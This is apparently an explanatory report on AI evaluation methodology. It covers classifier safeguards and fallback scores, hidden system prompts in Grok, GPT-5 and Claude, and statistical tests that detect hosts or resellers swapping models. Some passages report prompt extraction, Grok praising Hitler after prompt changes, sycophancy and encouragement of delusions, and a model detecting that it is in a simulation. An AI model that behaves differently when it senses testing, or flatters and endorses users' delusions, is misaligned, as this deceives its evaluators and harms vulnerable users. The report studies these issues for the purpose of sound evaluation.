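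Anthropic can measure Fable's capabilities directly by testing the weights without the classifiers, and so can outsiders to whom it gives access, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute. The problem is that most independent evaluators can't check those results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* goes too far in concluding that Anthropic's safeguards have made direct measurement impossible. It also argues that a score without the classifiers describes something the public can't use, and that a score with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them.

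A score for the weights alone helps in assessing danger because it indicates what someone could do if they stole the weights, beat the safeguards or obtained vetted access under false pretences. Anthropic considers theft a real possibility, and wrote that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of gaining Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities. A low score for Fable with its classifiers on would not be reassuring in that case.

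A score for the product is more useful to someone deciding whether to buy it. A security engineer whose requests mostly go to Opus 4.8 has little reason to pay twice as much per token for Fable, however well Mythos performs. Product scores also show whether the safeguards are working. If Fable did much better than Opus 4.8 on a hacking test, that would suggest the classifiers were missing requests they should catch.

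Even a single test run can produce several scores. Vals AI's counts for Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench yield three:

| How the evaluator counts | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| All 262 tasks, with help from fallback models | 22.9% | What a customer gets with fallback switched on |
| All 262 tasks, with any fallback counted as failure | 10.7% | How much of the whole job Fable finishes alone |
| Only the 67 tasks without fallback | 41.8% | How well Fable does on tasks its classifiers allow |

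The highest figure is nearly four times the lowest, though all three are for the same model on the same day. None of them measures how the weights would perform on all 262 tasks with the classifiers off. The 67 tasks that Fable finished alone may have been easier than the rest, which would make 41.8% too high an estimate. Fallback models helped solve only 32 of the other 195 tasks (16%), perhaps because those tasks were harder or because Opus was worse at them.

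An evaluator who can publish only one number should choose the product score, as long as it comes with the date, the interface, the fallback model and the share of tasks diverted to it. Labelling the score "Fable 5.1 with fallback" would stop most readers from mistaking it for a measure of the weights. Publishing the results for each task is better still, because readers who need a different number can calculate it.

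## Hidden prompts in Grok, GPT-5 and Claude: same weights, different behaviour

Even when a single known model writes every answer, text that the evaluator can't see may change the results. Before a chat model replies, the serving software joins several pieces of text into one sequence. The model maker's instructions usually come first, then those of the company that built the app, then the conversation, ending with the user's latest message. If W stands for the weights, s for all the hidden instructions and x for what the user wrote, the answer y follows

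$$P_W(y \mid s, x)$$

An evaluator chooses x and may have good evidence about W, but often knows nothing about s.

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes who can write these instructions and who can read them. Under OpenAI's published rules, the company's instructions outrank those of an app developer, which outrank the user's. If a developer's prompt tells the model to suggest healthy recipes, a user who asks what to cook will get a healthy recipe without knowing why. Each company usually sees only the part it wrote, so perhaps nobody has read the whole text. Asking the model to reveal it is unreliable because the prompt may forbid that. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, suggests a prompt that has the model decline to discuss its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". A provider can also rewrite the user's message, which was one of the methods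 Anthropic briefly planned to use in secret on Claude Fable 5.

### Three changes to Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. In February 2025, X users found an instruction in its prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat traced the discovery to screenshots by a user called Wyatt Walls. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". According to Fortune (2025), he also said that the employee had previously worked at OpenAI, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. It is unclear how long the line had been in the prompt.

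xAI described its prompts as open to users, which helps explain the quick discovery. But The Decoder (2025) reported that the prompt also told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin's explanation was that this kept the prompt from slipping into answers by accident.

The second change came on 14 May, when for a few hours Grok kept bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. xAI said someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give "a specific response on a political topic", but did not quote the new text. Grok also questioned how many Jews the Nazis had murdered. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the same change was to blame, though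 the company later said it was. People noticed the May change because the replies were public and bizarre. An instruction that tilted answers slightly, and only on one subject, could have lasted much longer.

The third change had the worst results. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI updated software upstream of the Grok bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update was active for 16 hours. Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler", and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. In the apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed outdated code that had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users, and said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

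xAI found the responsible text through ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. Its statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), names three instructions. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. None of them mentions Jews or Nazis, and someone reviewing the prompt might have approved all three. The danger appeared when Grok applied them to threads that already contained hate speech.

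On 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints that Grok's prompt now included an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. That instruction is not among the three xAI named. If xAI's analysis is right, anyone who had blamed the antisemitic posts on the media instruction would have been mistaken.

### What a published prompt can establish

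After the May incident, xAI started publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the public could review "every prompt change". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company also promised a review that employees could not bypass and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

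Publishing a system prompt lets evaluators look for instructions that would distort their tests, and run the prompt with and without a suspicious line. The February case suggests that users are good at spotting a blatant instruction once they can see it.

But the GitHub file is only a copy. The server builds the text it sends to the model from its own files, and that text can differ from the public copy. Someone may forget to update the public copy, or may change the live prompt without review, as happened in May. Other software may add text. xAI was already publishing prompts in July when, by its own account, outdated code upstream of the bot caused the trouble. A provider may also test different prompts on different users.

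The same limit applies to other companies. OpenAI publishes the base instructions for Codex, and Willison has quoted from the GPT-5.5 version. The file would not show anything that OpenAI's servers added afterwards.

### GPT-5's date and other hidden text in the API

Many evaluators use the API because it lets them write their own system prompt or leave it blank. Leaving it blank doesn't guarantee that the model receives no other instructions. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API and got the right answer (*GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*). The model's weights, trained months earlier, could not contain that date, so something else must have supplied it. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, which showed that his prompt had not replaced the hidden one.

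Another user, Tommy Hughes, got the model to produce what looked like the full hidden prompt. It included the date, a warning that code might need to read the output, and a "desired oververbosity" of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison could not confirm the text but thought it was probably accurate, since similar wording had leaked before. He then asked GPT-5 for its oververbosity setting, and the answer was about 3 out of 10. This is better evidence than most model self-reports, because the number matched Hughes's text even though Willison's question had not suggested one. Willison asked OpenAI to document the hidden prompt, saying he would be much more comfortable with it if he knew exactly what it contained.

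A default towards short answers could lower GPT-5's scores from graders who prefer long ones, as Arena's voters tended to. Extra text in the prompt can also make the right model fail an identity test.

The date caused a worse problem for Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulations. One simulation began on 10 August 2026, but the API gave the model the date 17 September 2025. In a trace published in *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, gpt-5-mini detected the conflict and generated a question about whether to simulate starting from the later date. A model may behave differently if it detects that it is in a simulation, so the hidden date can undermine a test of how it behaves when the stakes seem real. Andon Labs said no other provider supplied the date. Starting the simulation on the real date would help only at first, because the simulated date would soon move ahead of the real one.

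### The app and the API as two systems

Anthropic has published some of the clearest figures on how much an app's prompt can affect safety, because it knows it is comparing the same weights. In June 2026 it tested Fable 5 through the API without a system prompt, and again with a near-final version of the prompt for claude.ai, its chat app.

| Test of Claude Fable 5 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
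|---|---|---|
| Appropriate handling of long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 58% | 96% |
| Appropriate handling of long conversations about child safety | 88% | 96% |
| Harmless responses to single harmful requests | 96.9% | 98.5% |
| Refusals of single harmless requests | 0.01% | 0.49% |

On self-harm, Fable 5 scored 58% through the API, with a margin of error of 14 points, and 96% in the app. That is a very large difference even allowing for the margin of error. Fable 5 scored below the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 through the API, where Sonnet scored 74%, but above it in the app, where Sonnet scored 82%. The app tests also had Fable's classifiers switched on, but those target other subjects, so the prompt is the more likely cause of the improvement. Anthropic also credits the prompt.

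The system card says the prompt "largely dealt with" the model's regressions in this area. Anthropic's reviewers had found that the model more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, and more often gave users a diagnosis they had not mentioned. The new prompt reduced both. It had less effect on replies that endorsed self-harm as an effective way of coping, which Anthropic may have to address in training.

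Someone who uses Fable 5 through another company's app doesn't get this protection unless that company writes a similar prompt, as Anthropic encourages developers to do. Without the claude.ai prompt, the model may still refer people with eating disorders to a helpline that has closed, instead of the working one named in the prompt.

Outside researchers also find large differences between app and API, but they have more trouble explaining them. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the app and the API. They disabled memory and tools where they could, opened a new chat for each question, and sent the matching requests within seconds of each other. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The largest gap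 was on a test of sycophancy, which checks whether a model sides with the user in a moral dispute whichever side the user claims to be on. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on this test in the app.

The researchers then took system prompts that had circulated online and added them to their API requests for five of the systems. The API's answers then varied more from run to run, almost as much as the app's, but the accuracy gap between app and API only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore whether the app or the API did better.) The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the app and API may not have been running the same snapshot. An evaluator who finds a gap between app and API therefore can't assume that a hidden prompt caused it, or that adding a circulated prompt will remove it.

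*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) studied longer and more worrying conversations. Another AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT's GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times more often in the app than through the API. GPT-5 differed less between the two and behaved somewhat worse in the app. The sample was small, and the API requests went through the reseller OpenRouter. ChatGPT also began routing sensitive messages to other models in September 2025, shortly before the API tests in early October, so some of GPT-4o's apparent concern in the app may have come from another model.

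The same study tested GPT-5 through the API in October and compared the results with an earlier benchmark's August results on the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviours such as encouraging delusions outweighed helpful ones about tenfold. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the endpoint was still named gpt-5-chat-latest. Outside evaluators cannot tell whether OpenAI had changed the weights, the prompt or both.

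Neither the app nor the API is consistently safer. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires through both and found lower hostility scores through the API, despite an initial expectation that the apps might have stronger safety restrictions. An evaluator has to test whichever one the report will make claims about.

### Claude Code's word limit

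A prompt can make a product worse even when its author has tested it. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Claude Opus 4.7, released the same day, tended to be wordy. Several weeks of internal tests of the instruction had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

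Three changes were behind that spring's complaints: the instruction, the fault that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and a cut in Claude Code's default reasoning effort. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium on 4 March because long delays made the program seem frozen. It told users through a notice in the program and reversed the change on 7 April, after many of them said they preferred better answers to faster ones. None of the three changes affected the API, so a benchmark operator who sent requests straight to Opus 4.6 would not have seen the decline that people using the same weights in Claude Code rightly complained about.

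Anthropic now promises to run broad tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's prompt, and to introduce risky changes gradually. Outsiders can't easily confirm even a simple reversal. InfoQ relayed a Reddit user's report that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic announced the reversal.

### Measuring the effect of a prompt

The best way to isolate a prompt's effect is to change the prompt while keeping the model and questions the same. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) did this with 13 models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of detail. Some stressed refusing harmful requests, for example, while others stressed answering directly. They then tested the models on public sets of safe and unsafe requests.

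A model that refuses more unsafe requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may simply refuse more of everything. The researchers separated the two with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study perception. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z the function that converts a share into the matching point on a bell curve. Then

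$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A higher d′ means that the model separates safe from unsafe requests better. A lower c means that it is readier to refuse.

The kind of prompt affected c much more than d′. On average, c was 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing, and it was lower with the refusing prompts for all 13 models. The values of d′ that the study reports for particular kinds of prompt ranged only from 2.25 to 2.46. If d′ stays at 2.4, the drop in c raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. A tester who sent only unsafe requests would report a safer model and miss the increase in refusals of safe requests.

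Fable 5's results in the app fit this pattern, since it gave fewer harmful answers there and refused more harmless requests. But the evidence for the leading models is thin. The study tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the ten models with public weights. A small AI model also did the first round of grading.

Models can respond differently to the same information depending on whether it appears in the system prompt or the user's message. Neumann and colleagues told six models from 2024 which group the user belonged to, using one place or the other, and asked for descriptions of 50 groups. They scored each description for negative language and measured how much the score for each described group varied with the user's group. Scores varied more when the information was in the system prompt for every model except GPT-4o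 mini, where the variation was about equal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when its system prompt identified the user as a socialist. When the user's message gave the same fact, the model described centrists neutrally as drawing on ideas from left and right. An auditor who tests for bias only by typing "I am a socialist" could therefore miss bias that appears when an app stores that fact in its hidden prompt.

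### Secrecy and commitments

Companies have understandable reasons to hide prompts. An attacker who knows the exact rules can look for gaps in them, a competitor can copy months of tuning, and an app developer's prompt may contain confidential business information. But secrecy protects less than it seems to, because prompts leak. Wang and colleagues found circulating versions of the prompts for most of the systems they tested. xAI publishes its prompts and Anthropic's system card refers to a public prompt for claude.ai, so both companies evidently consider the risk acceptable.

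A company that won't publish its system prompt could show it to evaluators in confidence. Neumann and colleagues argue that audits should include system prompts. With the full text, an evaluator could run the kind of ablation that xAI and Anthropic ran after their incidents, and could do so before anyone was harmed. The evaluator would still have to trust the company that this was the prompt in use.

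A hash can narrow the room for deception. Before the test, the provider joins the full prompt s to a long random number r and publishes

$$h = \text{hash}(r \,\|\, s)$$

where ‖ means that one follows the other. Later, it gives r and s to the evaluator, who recomputes h. If the provider had tidied up the prompt in the meantime, the result would not match. The random number stops outsiders from confirming a guess at the prompt by hashing it themselves. Some prompts contain text that changes daily, such as the date, so the provider would commit to a template and list separately what fills each gap.

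The commitment prevents the provider from later claiming that it committed to a different prompt, but it doesn't show that the server used the prompt. Whether the hash would reveal a change depends on where the provider computes it. If outdated code added the three harmful lines to Grok's prompt in July 2025, a hash of the file on GitHub would have stayed the same, but a hash of the final text, taken just before it reached the model, would have changed when the update went live.

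## Hosts and resellers: testing a model's identity from its answers

An evaluator can check a hash of a provider's prompts only if the provider cooperates. Evaluators who reach a model through a host or reseller rarely have that cooperation, so they have to use the model's answers to judge which model they are testing.

Many hosts compete to serve the same public models, and quantization is an easy way to cut costs. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 14 at 4 bits. *API-TAIL* lists 21 endpoints for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on OpenRouter. The hosts advertised 16-bit weights for two of them, 8-bit for ten and 4-bit for three, and gave no precision for the other six. Someone who tests "Qwen3.8-27B" without choosing a host could be testing any of these endpoints.

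Resellers of closed models have a stronger temptation to swap models. They can charge for an expensive model and answer with a cheap one, and the customer has no copy of the expensive model to test against.

### Unofficial resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* studied what it calls shadow APIs, services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where the answers come from, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell. It found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

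In late 2025 the researchers tested eight models at three of these services, for a total of 24 endpoints. The worst result was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical exam questions, where it scored 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. In safety tests with one jailbreak method, the official model had a harmfulness score of 0.90 and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67, so a red-teamer who used any of the three would have reported a safer model than the one Google sells.

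The researchers tried to identify the model behind each endpoint with LLMmap, a program that finds the known model whose answers to a set of questions are closest to the system's. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this test. Some of the matches look like straightforward cheating. One reseller's GPT-4o mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, and two resellers' DeepSeek-Reasoner resembled DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before answering.

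Other matches are harder to believe. At two resellers, GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but its score on a mathematics competition fell by only 2 to 8 points. The researchers acknowledge that such a swap should have lowered the score far more. LLMmap can only pick from the models on its list, so it could have matched an unusual configuration of GPT-5 to GLM by accident. In two more cases, the match was a larger sibling of the advertised model (GPT-4o for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 for GPT-5 mini), and a reseller seeking profit would have little reason to make those swaps. The 11 failures are good evidence that something was wrong at many of these endpoints, but weaker evidence of which model was running.

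A correct match can also mislead evaluators. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, including on the endpoints where the model's medical score fell sharply. The researchers suspect that the resellers served the real model but switched off or cut short its reasoning to save money. If so, LLMmap identified the weights correctly, but the medical score was still not a valid measure of Google's product.

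### Comparing two sets of answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) treated the problem as the standard statistical question of whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

The evaluator first chooses some prompts, say 25. They collect ten answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model, called the reference, and ten from the endpoint.

Next, the evaluator measures how far apart the two sets are. To compare two answers to the same prompt, they line them up and find the share of positions at which both have the same token. Call this share k. If y and y′ are two answers from the reference P, and z and z′ are two answers from the endpoint Q, the distance is

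$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

where 𝔼 means the average over pairs of answers and MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose two reference answers match at 20% of positions on average, and so do two endpoint answers, but a reference answer and an endpoint answer match at only 18.5%. The distance is then 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.185 = 0.03. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be equal apart from chance, and the distance would be close to zero.

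Finally, the evaluator works out how large a distance chance alone would produce. They pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets, measure the distance between the sets, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of these distances are as large as the original, the evaluator concludes that the endpoint differs from the reference.

A test's power is how often it detects a real difference. With 250 answers of up to 50 tokens from each side, the median power was 77.4% against quantized copies and watermarked copies, whose text carries a hidden statistical pattern. Power falls when the API returns only text, because the evaluator must then compare characters instead of tokens. With only text, the test detected a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B every time, but an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time. It always detected a swap to a model from another family, and it detected swaps to the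 two closest Llama models about three quarters of the time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. They failed an endpoint only if its answers differed from both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit copy. Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang is a cofounder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that the researchers shared nothing with the company before publication.)

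A host can fail the test even when it runs the right model. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was 0.03 away from Meta's weights, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But in the sample answers that Gao and colleagues print, Perplexity's answers to the same prompt were unusually alike, which suggests a simpler explanation than a swapped model. A host running the right weights could cause this by ignoring the requested temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words.

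### Ranking one answer among many

Few customers send the same prompt ten times, so a dishonest host might notice an evaluator who does. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that avoids this pattern. The evaluator sends each prompt to the host once and runs it repeatedly only on their own copy of the model.

For each prompt, the evaluator runs the authentic model on their own machine and generates a number of answers, for example 100. They then score all of these answers, and the endpoint's answer, by how highly the authentic model ranked the tokens in them. If a of the m local answers score lower than the endpoint's answer, and b score the same, the endpoint's answer gets the rank

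$$r = \frac{a + U b}{m}$$

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint runs the authentic model, its answer is just another answer from the same source, and r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over many prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly. If the endpoint runs another model, that model will tend to choose words that the authentic one ranks lower, and the ranks will bunch up at one end.

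Zhu and colleagues report that their test detects quantization, harmful fine-tuning and complete substitution better than earlier methods given the same number of queries. It works only for open models, because the evaluator needs the weights and enough hardware to run them.

A hidden prompt can mislead both this test and model equality testing, because both examine wording and the prompt changes it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, counted tokens at 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% departed from the model's official format, in some cases because the host had added a system prompt. In a controlled experiment with five small open models, adding a system prompt of a single space made model equality testing report three of the five as different models.

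### Random numbers, obscure facts and choices of tool

Several methods from 2026 test for patterns in a model's answers that a hidden prompt is less likely to change. Evaluators can also use these methods on closed models if they trust some copy of the model, such as the developer's own endpoint, as a reference.

The cheapest relies on how badly language models imitate chance. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 trials, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Ten such requests in four languages give 40 sets of answers for each model. Bruckner compares two models' sets with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

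$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(p) + H(q)\right]$$

where p and q are the shares of each answer, and H is entropy, a measure in bits of how unpredictable the answers are. The divergence is 0 if the two models give each answer equally often and 1 if they have no answers in common. The evaluator averages it over the 40 sets.

Bruckner collected these answers from 165 models on OpenRouter for about $34. The test's equal error rate, the point at which it rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors, was 7.3%. With only eight of the 40 sets, or about 120 one-word answers, it rose to 10.6%. These rates are low enough for a first screening but too high to justify an accusation. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served a different model from the one they advertised, a test with a 7.3% error rate would catch about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 69 others,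 so most of the flagged endpoints would be genuine.

A real audit would probably have more errors, because Bruckner's genuine comparisons used two halves of one model's answers, collected from the same mix of hosts over the same period. Two genuine halves were closer than halves from different models 97% of the time, but this fell to 88% when the reference came from another host. In 10 of 34 cases, answers from two hosts serving the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Some of these hosts may have altered the model, or harmless differences in serving software may have affected the results. The test also doesn't work on models that always reason before they answer, which Bruckner excluded and which include some of the models that evaluators most want to check.

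*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Easy questions reveal little because most models can answer them, and a model may give a different answer each time to a question about something it never learned. The test uses obscure facts between these extremes, which a model answers consistently but other models answer differently. The answer can be wrong, because the test checks only whether the endpoint agrees with the reference.

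The evaluator starts by asking the developer's own endpoint for obscure numerical facts. They repeat each question with different wording and settings, and keep those to which the answer stays the same. They then ask the kept questions once more to measure how often the model disagrees with itself, and calculate a cautious upper limit for that rate, p₀. Finally, they put the questions to the suspect endpoint. If k of its n usable answers disagree with the reference, the evaluator flags the endpoint when

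$$\Pr(X \ge k) < 0.05, \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p_0)$$

which means that a model with an error rate of p₀ would produce so many disagreements less than 5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, disagreed with its own earlier answers on 4.3% of 681 questions. Allowing for the cautious limit and for chance, an endpoint that claims to serve it would fail at roughly 8%.

Across 16 models, the test detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price class. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost $0.67 once the questions were ready. The test can also detect partial substitution, but only when the substitute handles a fairly large share of requests. With two rounds of questions, the share needed for 95% power ranged from 15% to 55%, depending on the pair of models.

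Fang and colleagues also tested 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, six of which claimed to serve Claude models. Two of the seven were borderline, with disagreement rates of 8.2% and 9.0%, but on one platform both Claude models disagreed with the reference on more than 40% of questions. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The cheaper version failed on five of them and the more expensive version on one. *Real Money, Fake Models*, however, found no relation between a reseller's price and the loss of accuracy. The two findings are compatible, because Fang and colleagues compared two prices for one model on the same platform, while the earlier study compared prices across resellers and models. A suspiciously cheap tier may therefore be a warning sign, but a high price at an unknown reseller does not guarantee that the customer gets the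 advertised model.

The third habit is how a model chooses tools. Many AI agents work by calling other software, and some services return only the call, with no text to analyse. Wang and colleagues offer the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs with different names, and record which one it picks. The standard test repeats each of 20 tasks 50 times. The distance between two models is the sum of the squared differences between the shares of choices they give each tool. The evaluator judges this distance by shuffling, as in model equality testing.

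The tool test told apart the two models in all 630 pairs among 36 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, and in all 36 pairs among nine closed OpenAI models. It is much less sensitive to partial substitution. When GPT-4o mini answered half of the requests for GPT-4o, the endpoint still passed the test.

### How often the tests accuse an honest host

Two of these teams measured how often various tests flagged a model that was in fact the right one:

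| Test | Ordinary conditions | Varied prompts or settings | Comparison by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 0 of 36 | 10 of 15 | Wang and colleagues |
| Rank-based test | 2 of 36 | 8 of 15 | Wang and colleagues |
| Tool choices | 0 of 36 | 1 of 15 | Wang and colleagues |
| Model equality testing | 1 of 16 | 29 of 30 | Fang and colleagues |
| LLMmap | 5 of 16 | 19 of 30 | Fang and colleagues |
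| Obscure facts | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 | Fang and colleagues |

Each team designed its own comparison, in which its own test performed best. The samples are also small, and a test with no false alarms in 30 trials could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. Even so, both comparisons found that tests based on wording are unreliable when the evaluator doesn't know the host's prompt and settings.

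The figures for LLMmap also cast some doubt on the shadow API results. The shadow API study tested LLMmap on endpoints set up for the purpose and found a false alarm rate of only 3%, but just three of those endpoints served the model they were labeled as serving. Fang and colleagues tested 16 models and got false alarms on almost a third of them.

In one sense, model equality testing worked here. Gao and colleagues designed it to detect any change in the distribution of answers, and a new prompt or temperature changes that distribution. A detected change therefore doesn't by itself show that the weights are different.

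The result can depend on which test is used. Wang and colleagues ran three tests on the same nine OpenRouter endpoints. The tool test passed seven, the rank-based test two, and model equality testing one. Nobody outside the hosts knows what those endpoints were running, so outsiders can't tell which test was right. On Qwen3-8B, for example, the rank-based test and model equality testing both reported a difference, although the token count showed no hidden prompt. The host may have been serving a quantized copy that still picked the same tools.

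### API-TAIL: allowing for honest differences in settings

*API-TAIL*, from TokenRhythm Technologies, also examines wording, but it tries to distinguish the effects of a host's settings from those of a substitute model. Settings shift all of a host's answers together, whereas partial substitution adds a few very surprising ones.

The evaluator sends about 200 ordinary prompts, once each, and then feeds the returned text through their own copy of the claimed model. At each position t, that copy gives the probability of the token that the host returned. The surprise of the token, $s_t$, is minus the logarithm of that probability. The copy's full list of probabilities also gives the surprise to expect at that position, $H_t$, and its variance, $\sigma_t^2$. For a whole answer at temperature T, the score is

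$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

A typical answer from the claimed model scores around 0. A score of 3 means the answer is three standard deviations more surprising than expected from that model.

The evaluator doesn't know the host's temperature, so they try every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keep the one that brings the sum of all the answers' scores closest to zero. This cancels out the host's temperature and much of the effect of its other settings. They then count the answers that still score above 3.

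Even an honest host will produce a few answers that look wrong. To set a limit, the evaluator runs the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 plausible configurations, with different temperatures, repetition penalties, a default system prompt, and weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits. For each configuration, they find the number of wrong-looking answers that an honest host would exceed in only 5% of audits. The highest of these numbers becomes the limit. For Qwen3.8-27B with long answers, the limit was 5 out of 200, so the test raises an alarm if at least six answers look wrong. If a host sends 10% of requests to a substitute, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, and the test detects it if at least six of the 200 look wrong.

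The company tried this on 143,955 answers from real endpoints. It considered 26 of the endpoints honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, and the highest false-alarm rate among them was 6.9%. It based that judgment on the hosts' documentation and on a short check that the endpoints obeyed the temperature setting. This evidence doesn't prove that they were honest, but wrongly including a dishonest endpoint could only have raised the highest rate, so 6.9% is probably not too low.

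Alibaba's own endpoint for Qwen applies a penalty that discourages repetition. If the set of honest configurations had not included such penalties, the test would have flagged the developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers.

To measure power, the company mixed real answers from other models into answers from the claimed one. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and answer length. The results for Qwen3.8-27B show where the test struggles:

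| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |

All three weak results involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version of the same model. On long answers from the developer's platform, the test's power never rose above 0.07, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. The same substitute was much easier to detect when an outside host served it, so how a company serves a substitute can matter as much as which one it uses. This weakness matters because leaving an old version running under a new name is one of the most likely accidents.

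The company adjusted model equality testing and the rank-based test to accept the same range of honest settings, and neither then caught any of the 10% substitutions it tried. *API-TAIL* adapted both methods itself, so their inventors might get better results. A test that compares whole batches has to allow for every shift that an honest host might cause, and a 10% substitution falls within that allowance.

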